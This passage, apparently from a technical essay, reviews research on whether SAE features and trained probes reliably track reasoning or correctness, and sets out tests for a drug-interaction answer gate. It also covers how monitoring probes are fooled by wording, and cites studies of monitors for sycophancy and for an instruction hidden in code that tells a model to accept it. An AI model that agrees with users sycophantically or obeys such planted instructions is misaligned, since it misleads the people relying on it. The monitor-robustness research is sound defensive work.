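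Taking the largest of eight effects makes little difference here, because with 500 texts on each side, chance alone would push fewer than 1% of features past a d of 0.2, even with eight attempts. The lack of a control is a bigger problem. The comparison was with unaltered text, not text with three unrelated words inserted, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the text. Putting the tokens at the front, which produces some of the least natural text, worked best for about 70% of the features in the one combination where methods were compared.

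For that combination (Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths problems), the candidate features' average value was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 with the inserted words and 558.3 on reasoning text, so a few words closed 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. However, a few features with very large values dominate that average. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by that measure the words closed only 36% of the gap. Passing a gate depends on whether the rise is enough to cross the threshold, which d doesn't measure.

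### Writing counterexamples

A feature that ignores inserted words could still respond to a longer pattern, such as a way of opening a paragraph. To test for this, Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature, with its value at every token. Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote five non-reasoning texts that fit the hypothesis and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that were supposed to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

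The researchers ran all of these through the original model. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it scored above half the feature's highest value on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it scored below 5% of that value. Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

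The test covered up to 20 context-dependent features from each main combination, 248 in total, and none passed. Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 126 features from the additional runs also failed.

Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B is one of the clearest cases. The examples that activate it most strongly are all worked solutions to simple maths problems, so "planning a solution" would be a reasonable label. Its activation on them is about 677, so the two cut-offs are about 339 and 34.

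| Text | Does it contain reasoning? | Value of feature 4010 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution in the "First, I need to" style, which works out that sharing 9 cookies among 3 friends calls for division | Yes | About 677 |
| Someone who says "First, I need to wipe the table" and then talks about crumbs and paper towels | No | About 677 |
| The cookie solution reworded, so that it simply divides 9 cookies by 3 people and gives each friend 3 | Yes | Below about 34 |

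The feature detects the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Nobody could have discovered this from the top examples alone, because the phrase and the reasoning always appear together in them.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. One "non-reasoning" text describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is a small piece of reasoning. One "paraphrase" states a conclusion about the ethical risks of AI but drops the planning that came before it in the original. Gemini wrote the hypotheses, the texts and the verdicts, and the paper doesn't describe any human check that the paraphrases kept the reasoning. The count of zero out of 248 is therefore probably too low, although cases as clear as feature 4010 don't depend on Gemini's judgement.

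### Why sparsity could favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might pick up a surface cue instead of the reasoning that accompanies it. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term b·g stands for the rest of the reasoning, which differs from text to text. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an expected squared length of b². The SAE represents h by a list of feature values z, chosen to minimise

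‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the k directions, all at right angles to each other. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every unit of feature value.

Because the directions are at right angles, the best value for each can be found separately. It is the original value moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the original was smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a value of max(a − λ/2, 0). The reasoning content loses up to λ/2 in every one of its directions, and it has little in any of them to begin with. The theorem limits how much of it survives on average:

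E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose the cue and the reasoning content are equally strong (a = b = 1), the penalty λ is 0.2, and the reasoning is spread over 900 directions. The cue drops from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its squared size. The reasoning content has a typical size of 1/√900, or about 0.033, in each direction. This is well below the cut-off of 0.1, so almost all of it becomes zero. With u = 3, the bound is 0.798 × 0.0111 / 3, or about 0.003, so the SAE keeps at most 0.3% of the reasoning content. If the reasoning were spread over only 100 directions, u would be 1 and the bound would be 48%.

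The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If reasoning had one, the penalty would preserve it as readily as it preserves the cue. So the theorem explains how the penalty could favor a cue over reasoning if reasoning is spread out, but it gives no evidence that reasoning is spread out in real models.

It also describes a penalty that many SAEs don't use. For TopK SAEs with K active features, the paper proves that the surviving share is at most

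K/(k − 1) · (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With 900 directions and K = 64, the value in Tillman and Mossing's SAE for GPT-4o, the limit is about 120%, so it rules nothing out.

### What the failures leave open

The experiments tested single features that differ most between reasoning text and general text. That choice favours style features, since style is one of the biggest differences between the two. Some of the Pile texts may contain reasoning, which would push a genuine reasoning feature down the ranking. The 64-token texts are about 50 words long, too short for a model to make a plan, run into an obstacle and revise the plan.

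The criteria are also strict, since six successful counterexamples are enough to fail a feature even if it is right on nearly all ordinary text. That is a fair test of whether a feature represents reasoning. But a gate builder needs to know how often counterexamples occur in real drafts, because one that almost never occurs matters much less than one that occurs every day.

Most importantly, the results don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found evidence for something like this. They used GPT-5 to label parts of models' mathematical reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or making a deduction, and trained probes on the full activations to tell the operations apart. In Qwen3-8B, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.937,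 against 0.849 for the best text-only classifier. On passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, the probes still reached 0.919.

These probes seem to have learned something beyond wording, though probes can learn wording too, so the activations may carry information about the kind of reasoning the model is doing even if no single SAE feature does. The labels are imperfect (GPT-5 matched the human majority on 76% of a sample), and they cover only the kind of step the model is taking, not whether the step is right.

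A different kind of SAE might also do better. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, so that a single word has less influence. They chose one feature for each of five reasoning patterns, including backtracking, where the writer gives up on one plan and tries another. They fixed each feature's cut-off before testing the feature on three versions of each passage: the original, a rewrite that keeps the reasoning but not the cue words, and a rewrite that keeps the cue words but not the reasoning.

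With the cue words removed, the best chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the backtracking passages. Two standard token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

But backtracking is the most favourable result in the paper. Its overall measure averages the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores, so a feature that was never active would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of one chunk-level design scored only modestly above 50%, between 59.2% and 64.0%. The comparison also favoured the chunk-level SAEs, because the researchers built the cue-only passages around words that activated the token-level ones.

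### Whether ordinary features survive rewording

Reasoning is an unusually abstract concept, so a feature for drug interactions might be more reliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested ordinary features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 texts that activate it, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many also activated the feature.

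Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, all but 82 were active on more than half of the new texts, but 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, looked at 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, so bad writing doesn't explain most of the failures.

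About 6% of clearly interpretable features therefore miss at least half of the text they should respond to. The share could be higher for narrow concepts, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples or that stopped responding when they shortened the examples. These exclusions left about a fifth of their sample. Their new texts could also reuse the original vocabulary, so a feature that depends on a cue word might still respond to them.

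In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases, a harder test, and found that rare features are much less stable than common ones. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Features active on at least half of all tokens stayed active under paraphrase more than 95% of the time. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens stayed active 65% of the time in a small SAE and 58.5% of the time in a larger one that also kept more features active.

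The cause seems to be competition for the K places. A paraphrase shifts all the feature values slightly, and a feature barely above the cut-off can lose its place to another. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Allowing more active features made this worse, with the stability of rare features falling from 64.5% at K = 32 to 49.7% at K = 128.

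A drug-interaction feature would probably be even rarer in general text, and Huang and colleagues left features below 0.5% out of these averages. A gate that takes the highest value over a whole draft has some protection, because the feature has to stay active at only one token. But if it isn't active at any token, the gate withholds a correct answer because of how the model phrased it.

### A clear label and a real effect

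Builders may also assume that a feature with a clear label has a strong effect on what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption on 90 SAEs for three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured usefulness by steering the model with each feature and checking whether the output moved towards the concept while staying fluent and on task.

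The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means that when two SAEs were compared, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The researchers then selected the features with the strongest effect on the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering, but the improvement was unrelated to interpretability (correlation −0.069).

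These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so a builder can't use them to predict whether one well-labelled feature will steer the model. A feature that steers the model also isn't necessarily grounded, as Che and Li's retest of the familiarity features showed. Still, an interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature affects the output.

In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top candidate reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, and none improved its reasoning. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They added twice each feature's highest natural value, so the drop may only show that amplifying features this strongly damages the model.

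### A procedure for the drug-interaction feature

The builder of the drug gate can adapt these tests with little computing. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU per combination to find candidates and insert words, and about two more hours for the counterexamples. Most of the expense would be pharmacists' time.

1. Fix the layer, the feature, the way of combining tokens and the threshold t before writing any test texts, as Wang and colleagues did with their chunk-level features. A builder who adjusts them afterwards can keep going until the feature passes.

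2. Find the trigger words. Run the model on a few hundred correct drafts about interactions, and list the tokens, pairs and triples where this feature is highest. A pharmacist can add jargon such as "contraindicated" or "CYP2C9", the name of an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. Don't reuse these drafts in the later steps.

3. Insert the words into 500 health texts that don't discuss interactions, such as instructions for storing tablets. Make a second copy of each text with three unrelated words inserted in the same places, which is the control missing from the original experiment. Report d, but also the share of texts that reach t. If 2% of the control texts reach t and 30% of the texts with trigger words do, the words alone are opening the gate.

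4. Write fluent texts that use the words without the concept. Examples include a leaflet paragraph about how the liver breaks down a single drug, or a short history of warfarin. A pharmacist should confirm that none of them discusses how two drugs act together. These texts are closer to what a model would really write than texts with stray words in them.

5. Take correct drafts that pass the gate and rewrite them in everyday language without the trigger words: "Both of these can make you bleed, and the risk is higher if you take them together." A pharmacist who hasn't seen the scores should confirm that the advice is unchanged. Then count how many rewrites still reach t. If few do, the gate is withholding the answers that patients would find easiest to understand.

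6. Let a language model search for failures. Show it the feature's top examples and the results so far, and have it write more texts of both kinds for several rounds. Its successes reveal what the feature responds to but not how often that happens, so the builder should then count how many ordinary drafts contain the same pattern.

None of these studies sets a pass mark, so the builder has to decide how many failures to tolerate. If none of the 300 texts in step 4 reaches t, the true share of similar texts that would reach it is probably below 1%. If many do, the feature is better labeled "pharmacology vocabulary" and shouldn't count as evidence in a release rule. It could still help send questions to the right department.

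If the feature fails only in step 5, the builder could lower the threshold or combine several related features. Either change also makes the gate easier to open, so the builder has to repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new score. The builder has to repeat the whole procedure if the model or the SAE is replaced, or if the score has been used in training.

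## Testing whether a trained probe responds to wording and jargon

If the SAE feature fails these tests, the builder could train a probe on labelled drafts instead. The probe may still rely on surface cues, because training rewards any pattern that separates the correct drafts from the incorrect ones. If the correct drafts are also more technical, the probe can do well by detecting technical language.

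### Probes that detect harmful requests

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from probes built to block harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested a common way of detecting such requests in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate a harmful dataset from a harmless one, using a model's last-layer activations at the last token of each request. They tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters.

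| Test requests | Correct label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from the training datasets | Either | Above 98% |
| Dolly, a harmless dataset not used in training | Harmless | 79% to 95% |
| HarmBench and AdvBench, harmful datasets not used in training | Harmful | 0% to 43% |
| Harmful requests with the harmful content replaced | Harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The same replaced requests, paraphrased | Harmless | 83% to 100% |

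On new datasets, the probes classified most requests as harmless, regardless of content. One probe on Gemma 3 27B classified every HarmBench request as harmless. Because each new dataset contains only harmful or only harmless requests, these accuracies depend on the probe's cut-off as well as on how it ranks requests. A probe could score HarmBench requests above Dolly requests and still classify both as harmless, in which case a gate using that fixed cut-off would miss the harmful ones.

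To find out what the probes might be using, Wang and colleagues compared them with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words and has no access to the model. For each request, it computes

score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ n_w · log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless))

Here n_w is the number of times the word or short phrase w appears in the request, and P(w | harmful) is how common w is in harmful training requests. A word that is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones adds log 10 to the score each time it appears. On new requests from the training datasets, this classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone therefore nearly separates the datasets, so a probe's 98% on them is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. The classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words.

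A more direct test of the probes used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these requests is "harmless", so an accuracy of 8% means the probe flagged 92% of them. The test was probably harsher than it looks, because most of the innocent requests seem to have been close copies of requests the probe had been trained to label harmful. I infer this from the reported percentages, which are too fine-grained to have come from only a held-out fifth of the smaller datasets.

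GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent requests to change their sentence form. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets tested, so the form had caused most of the false alarms. The improvement doesn't show that the probe responds to content, because these probes call most requests in an unfamiliar form harmless, which was the correct answer here. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would show whether the probe also calls those harmless.

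Individual words can also trigger false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

None of these probes predicts whether an answer is correct, so the percentages don't carry over to a competence gate. But a competence probe could have the same weakness, because the weakness comes from the training data. In the harmful datasets, sentence form correlated with harmfulness. In a set of drug drafts, correctness could correlate with length, clinical vocabulary or citations of guidelines, and the usual test on held-out drafts from the same set wouldn't show whether the probe had learned correctness or one of these features.

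Probes don't have to fail this way. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request requires information from outside the model, whether it requires calculation or comparison, and whether it requires an action that changes something, such as a booking. These three yes-or-no labels give eight combinations. They wrote half of the 1,600 training requests in sets of eight, with one request for each combination in the same scenario, so a request's topic was little help in predicting its labels.

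They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a live inventory check, but the request already gives the number. On this set, probes on four models beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. The text-only classifiers used word counts, short strings of characters, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning. They were trained on the same requests as the probes, so the balanced data alone can't explain the gap.

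An alternative is to avoid labelled training data. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, 2026) used single neurons in open models to detect harmful text. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers chose neurons based on which passages activate them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

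This is some evidence that internal signals carry more than the presence of particular words. It's compatible with the naive Bayes result, because a keyword search is a much weaker baseline than a classifier that has learned from thousands of words. And a neuron not trained on a dataset can't learn that dataset's quirks, although it can still respond to a surface cue, as many SAE features do.

### How much the original activations add

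A gate builder who uses activations presumably expects them to contain something that the finished text doesn't. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this expectation. They asked whether a classifier needs the activations from the run that produced the answer, or does as well with activations from the same model reading a similar transcript.

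Their main task concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. After the user hints at an answer, the model judges whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong. The classifier has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so the answer itself doesn't reveal this. The classifier is a small set of extra weights that become active only after the conversation ends, so it can use the activations from the whole conversation without changing them.

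The researchers trained and tested four classifiers, one on the original conversation and one on each of three altered versions. All four had to predict what happened in the original run.

| Version of the conversation | What it keeps from the original | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| With an added system prompt | Exact text and chat format | 0.95 to 0.97 |
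| Packed into a single user message | Exact text | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Paraphrased | Meaning | 0.87 to 0.91 |

The original activations beat the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014 AUROC, and for one of the four models the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero. In a second task, where an instruction hidden in a code submission tells the model to accept it, the gains were about 0.01 in the two models tested. It doesn't seem that the gains were small because the classifier can't use hidden information. When the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, the same kind of classifier could learn to tell which they had done.

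For these tasks, the experiment rules out a large advantage from having the original run. The 0.014 difference doesn't measure how much activations add to the text, because the altered versions also supply activations, and a model that rereads the same words will probably repeat much of the same computation.

The gap between the original and the paraphrase was larger, at 0.02 to 0.10 across the two tasks. Part of this gap must arise because the exact wording affects how the model behaves. In about 15% of the sycophancy test cases, paraphrasing the post changed the correct label, because the model gave a different answer to the version without a hint. All the classifiers did worse on these cases, but the original activations often led by more. Since competence has to hold when a question is reworded, a builder could look for such cases by asking each question twice in different words, and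 report the gate's results on them separately.

A probe can also work with activations from a model that didn't write the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that check whether an answer contains claims that its source documents don't support. (The title uses "grounding" for this kind of support, not for a signal's role in producing an answer.) The probes use activations from an observer model that reads the documents and the answer. With four observer models, they reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. Much of the evidence was therefore in the text, but it took a trained probe to extract it.

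### What correctness probes use

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

To test how much of the probe's performance depends on vocabulary, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and put them into a fixed sentence: "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B], and [Concept C]." They gave the model this sentence instead of the question and trained a new probe on the resulting activations to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly. They then compared how far each probe's AUROC was above 0.5. For example, if the full-question probe scored 0.80 and the stripped-question probe scored 0.725, the names and nouns would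 recover 75% of the signal (0.225/0.30).

On the factual sets, nouns and names recovered 54%, 74% and 75%, which fits the earlier evidence that familiarity with a subject predicts correctness. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they recovered 76%, perhaps because words like "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, the stripped-question probe did no better than chance, so knowing that a problem mentions a savings account doesn't help predict whether the model will get the arithmetic right.

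The other test replaced the model's own activations with those of another model reading the same question. Over the full test sets, this worked about as well. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the maths problems. So they looked only at questions where only one model was right. On those, the model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage for factual questions and none for maths.

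If a different model's activations predict correctness equally well, the prediction can't depend on the particular computation that produces the answer. A probe could therefore be accurate on most questions without its signal coming from that computation. That may be acceptable if the gate only needs to be right on average. But a builder who justifies the gate by claiming that it measures something specific to the answering model should report its accuracy on questions where similar models disagree.

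Besides the simple text classifier described earlier, these comparisons suggest two baselines for the drug gate, both trained on the same graded drafts:

- A classifier on embeddings of the question and draft. This covers meaning that word counts miss.
- A probe on a different model that reads the question and draft. If it matches, the signal isn't specific to the model that wrote the draft.

A probe that beats the text classifiers but not the observer model may still be useful, though the builder would have less reason to describe its score as evidence about how the answering model reached its answer.

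### Technical style, odd wording and stated confidence

Few studies directly test how jargon, expert tone or stated confidence affects a correctness probe. The closest is *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026). They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, the medical exam set described earlier, with its correct answer and with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, abbreviated clinical notes, and casual internet English. This gave 4,000 versions.

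Mishra and colleagues gave each of four small models a question and answer, then asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained the probe on activations at the last token of this prompt, using 400 of the questions in textbook style, and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles.

AUROC was on average about 0.10 lower in the three other styles than in textbook prose. The drop ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 depending on the model and was largest for clinical notes. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training. It fell more on other exam datasets, by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another, and question format didn't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the signal depends on the structure of the dataset as well as on medical knowledge.

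A drop of 0.10 is fairly reassuring compared with the collapse of the harmful-request probes. However, the researchers chose the best layer for each style using that style's test questions. A deployed gate must use one layer for all styles, so its drop could be larger, although several layers usually did about equally well.

These AUROC figures also don't measure whether a style raises scores overall, because each one compares right and wrong answers in the same style. If technical wording raised every technical answer's score by 0.3, whether the answer was right or wrong, the ranking within each style would stay the same, and so would its AUROC. But a gate applies one threshold to all styles, so many more wrong technical answers would pass.

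Probes might do worse on unusual wording even when their training data includes it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The researchers then added typos, scrambled the word order or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, and the AUROC still fell.

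They therefore attribute the fall to the model's representation of the statements as well as to the probe. The fall was steeper for some models than others, with no sign that larger models were less affected. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 70B did worst of the models compared. The changes to the statements were mostly artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that natural rewording is harder to produce reliably. In the drug gate, typos would usually be in the patient's question rather than the model's draft, so a builder should test misspelled questions even if all the drafts look polished.

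There is even less evidence about stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found a probe for accuracy to be nearly at right angles to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. If w is the probe's direction and v is the confidence direction, moving the activations h a distance c along v changes the probe's score, w·h, by c(w·v), which is close to zero. A model could therefore become more confident in this sense without raising the probe's score much. But a draft written in a confident tone has different words throughout, which could change the activations in many directions other than v.

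Hedging is a poor guide to correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and the degree of hedging predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56. A correctness probe that scores far above this on similar questions must be using more than hedging, although hedging could still push individual drafts over the threshold.

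### Readers also respond to tone

Studies of human readers matter to anyone who uses human grades as training labels, though they don't measure what a probe does. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people saw a "helper" tell a "worker" where to place a puzzle piece, read the worker's reply, and rated how likely the piece was to be in the right place. Generic replies averaged 77.6 out of 100 and hedged ones 56.1, although accuracy on the pieces in these puzzles was only 36%.

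Hedging also made the raters more discerning. They rated correct placements 27.7 points higher than incorrect ones when replies were hedged, but rated both the same when replies were generic. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone to explanations. It cites earlier work in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers.

If pharmacists gave confident drafts better grades than they deserved, a probe trained on those grades would also score confident drafts too high. Its AUROC would still look good because the test grades would contain the same error. Grading each draft against a written reference reduces this risk. The builder can also give two pharmacists the same advice in different tones and see whether the grades change.

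### A four-cell test

The simplest direct test uses right and wrong answers, each in plain and technical wording. The builder takes questions that have both a correct and an incorrect draft and rewrites each draft in both styles, so every question contributes to all four cells. Here is an invented example for the warfarin question, with a threshold of 0.60. The last column assumes scores in each cell follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

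| Answer and wording | Example | Mean score | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | "Don't take these together, because you could bleed badly." | 0.55 | 31% |
| Right, technical | "Avoid concomitant use owing to elevated haemorrhagic risk." | 0.85 | 99% |
| Wrong, plain | "You can safely take these together." | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Wrong, technical | "Concomitant use carries no clinically significant haemorrhagic risk." | 0.62 | 58% |

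The effect of wording is the average difference between technical and plain drafts with the same advice:

((0.85 − 0.55) + (0.62 − 0.30)) / 2 = 0.31

The effect of correctness is the average difference between right and wrong drafts with the same wording:

((0.55 − 0.30) + (0.85 − 0.62)) / 2 = 0.24

The probe's score responds to correctness, but more to wording. The gate releases the average incorrect draft in technical language and holds back the average correct draft in plain language. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to release the average correct plain draft also releases the average incorrect technical one.

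AUROC would hide most of the problem. With the same bell curves, it is 0.96 for plain drafts, 0.95 for technical ones, and still 0.80 when all four cells are pooled in equal numbers. But it falls to 0.31 when the builder compares only right plain drafts with wrong technical ones, which means the wrong draft usually scores higher. The builder should report this comparison and the share released from each cell along with the overall figure.

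The result is meaningful only if the two versions differ in wording alone, so they should be about the same length, put the conclusion in the same place and express the same degree of certainty. As with the earlier rewrites, a pharmacist should check both versions without seeing the scores. The builder should also rewrite some technical drafts in different technical words. If that moves the score by 0.1, part of the apparent effect of jargon may come from rewriting itself. A second round could keep the vocabulary fixed and vary only the tone, from hedged to certain.

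A hundred questions would probably be enough to detect an effect this large. If the wording effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average effect is 0.15/√100, or 0.015. The share released from each cell is less certain. If 58 of 100 are released, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 48% to 68%.

One drawback of the rewritten drafts is that the model didn't generate them, so the builder has to run them through it as finished text. Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying a conversation word for word gave almost the same classifier performance as using the live activations, so replay itself does little harm, but a draft in someone else's words is a bigger change. As a check, the builder can ask the model to answer the same questions in each style, have pharmacists grade the answers, and compare probe scores for drafts with the same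 grade. This check is more realistic but less controlled, because the requested style could also change how often the model is right.

If wording has a large effect, the builder can retrain the probe with equal numbers of drafts from all four cells, so that technical language no longer predicts the label. The builder then needs to test the new probe on new questions and on a style that was missing from its training, such as clinical shorthand. Otherwise the probe could pass by ignoring only the cue that the builder had balanced. The builder could also have a model rewrite every draft in a standard style before the probe scores it. But that model could correct or introduce a mistake, and the score would then apply to a different answer from the one the patient sees.

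## Testing for wrong answers with the right concepts active

A gate could pass every test of wording and still release wrong answers, because a model can recall something real about a subject and draw a false conclusion from it. A builder has to examine the wrong answers to find out how often this happens.

### Errors that come from a real association

The most direct evidence comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, who sorted models' answers into three groups. They illustrate the groups with sentences for a model to complete:

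- Correct recall: "Barack Obama studied in the city of" leads to "Chicago", because training text links Obama strongly with Chicago.
- Associated error: "Barack Obama was born in the city of" also leads to "Chicago", through the same link. He was born in Honolulu.
- Detached error: "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" leads to "Portland". The model knows nothing about her, so the answer has little to do with her name.

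Their example of correct recall is wrong, because Obama taught in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mistake shows how convincing a wrong answer can be when it is associated with the subject.

The experiments used less ambiguous facts from Wikidata about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B each completed 12,293 sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is".

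### Sorting the errors by blocking attention

Attention is the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If P is the distribution before blocking and Q the distribution after it, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

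The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and log 2 (about 0.69) if the two distributions have no tokens in common. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as detached otherwise.

| Group | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Detached errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

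This rule partly determines the result. The researchers selected associated errors for their heavy dependence on the name, so a lot of information should flow from the name to the answer. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a separate check, in which they corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token. Each change strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors. But the name's activations reach the answer mainly through attention, so if blocking that attention matters, corrupting the name will usually matter too.

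The number of associated errors also depends on the cut-off. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, and the rule would have classified them as detached if they had been wrong. A lower cut-off would reclassify some of the 7,381 detached errors as associated.

### What detectors miss

The researchers then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

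| Signal | Detached errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree gave the same pattern, with 0.84 on detached errors and 0.62 on associated ones.

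The high scores in the first column partly reflect the sorting rule, since a detector can find detached errors by measuring how little the answer depends on the name. The rule is a less likely explanation for the low scores in the second column, because it should have made those errors easier to find. Every associated error lies above the cut-off. If half of the correct answers lie below it and the rest depend on the name as much as the associated errors do, a detector that treated heavy dependence as a sign of error would score about 0.75. So even the 0.69 could arise without any information about correctness.

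Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After learning to refuse 1,000 detached errors while keeping its correct answers, LLaMA refused 82% of new detached errors, but it refused associated errors about as often as correct answers (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new associated errors.

### A gate that recognises recall perfectly

Suppose a gate's signal told recall from guessing without a single mistake. On LLaMA's answers, the gate would withhold all the detached errors and release everything else:

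1,406 / (3,506 + 1,406) = 28.6%

More than a quarter of its releases would be false. For Mistral the figure is 27.7%.

The gate would still be much better than having none, since 71.5% of LLaMA's answers were wrong and the gate would stop 84% of those. A cleaner recall signal wouldn't improve it, because this one is already perfect. The builder could add the last-token detector as a second check. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Adding it would reduce false releases to about 19% of all released answers, but would also block about a third of the correct answers.

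These percentages depend on the questions, and many of these were about obscure people. Cheang and colleagues split the people into three groups by page views:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Detached errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

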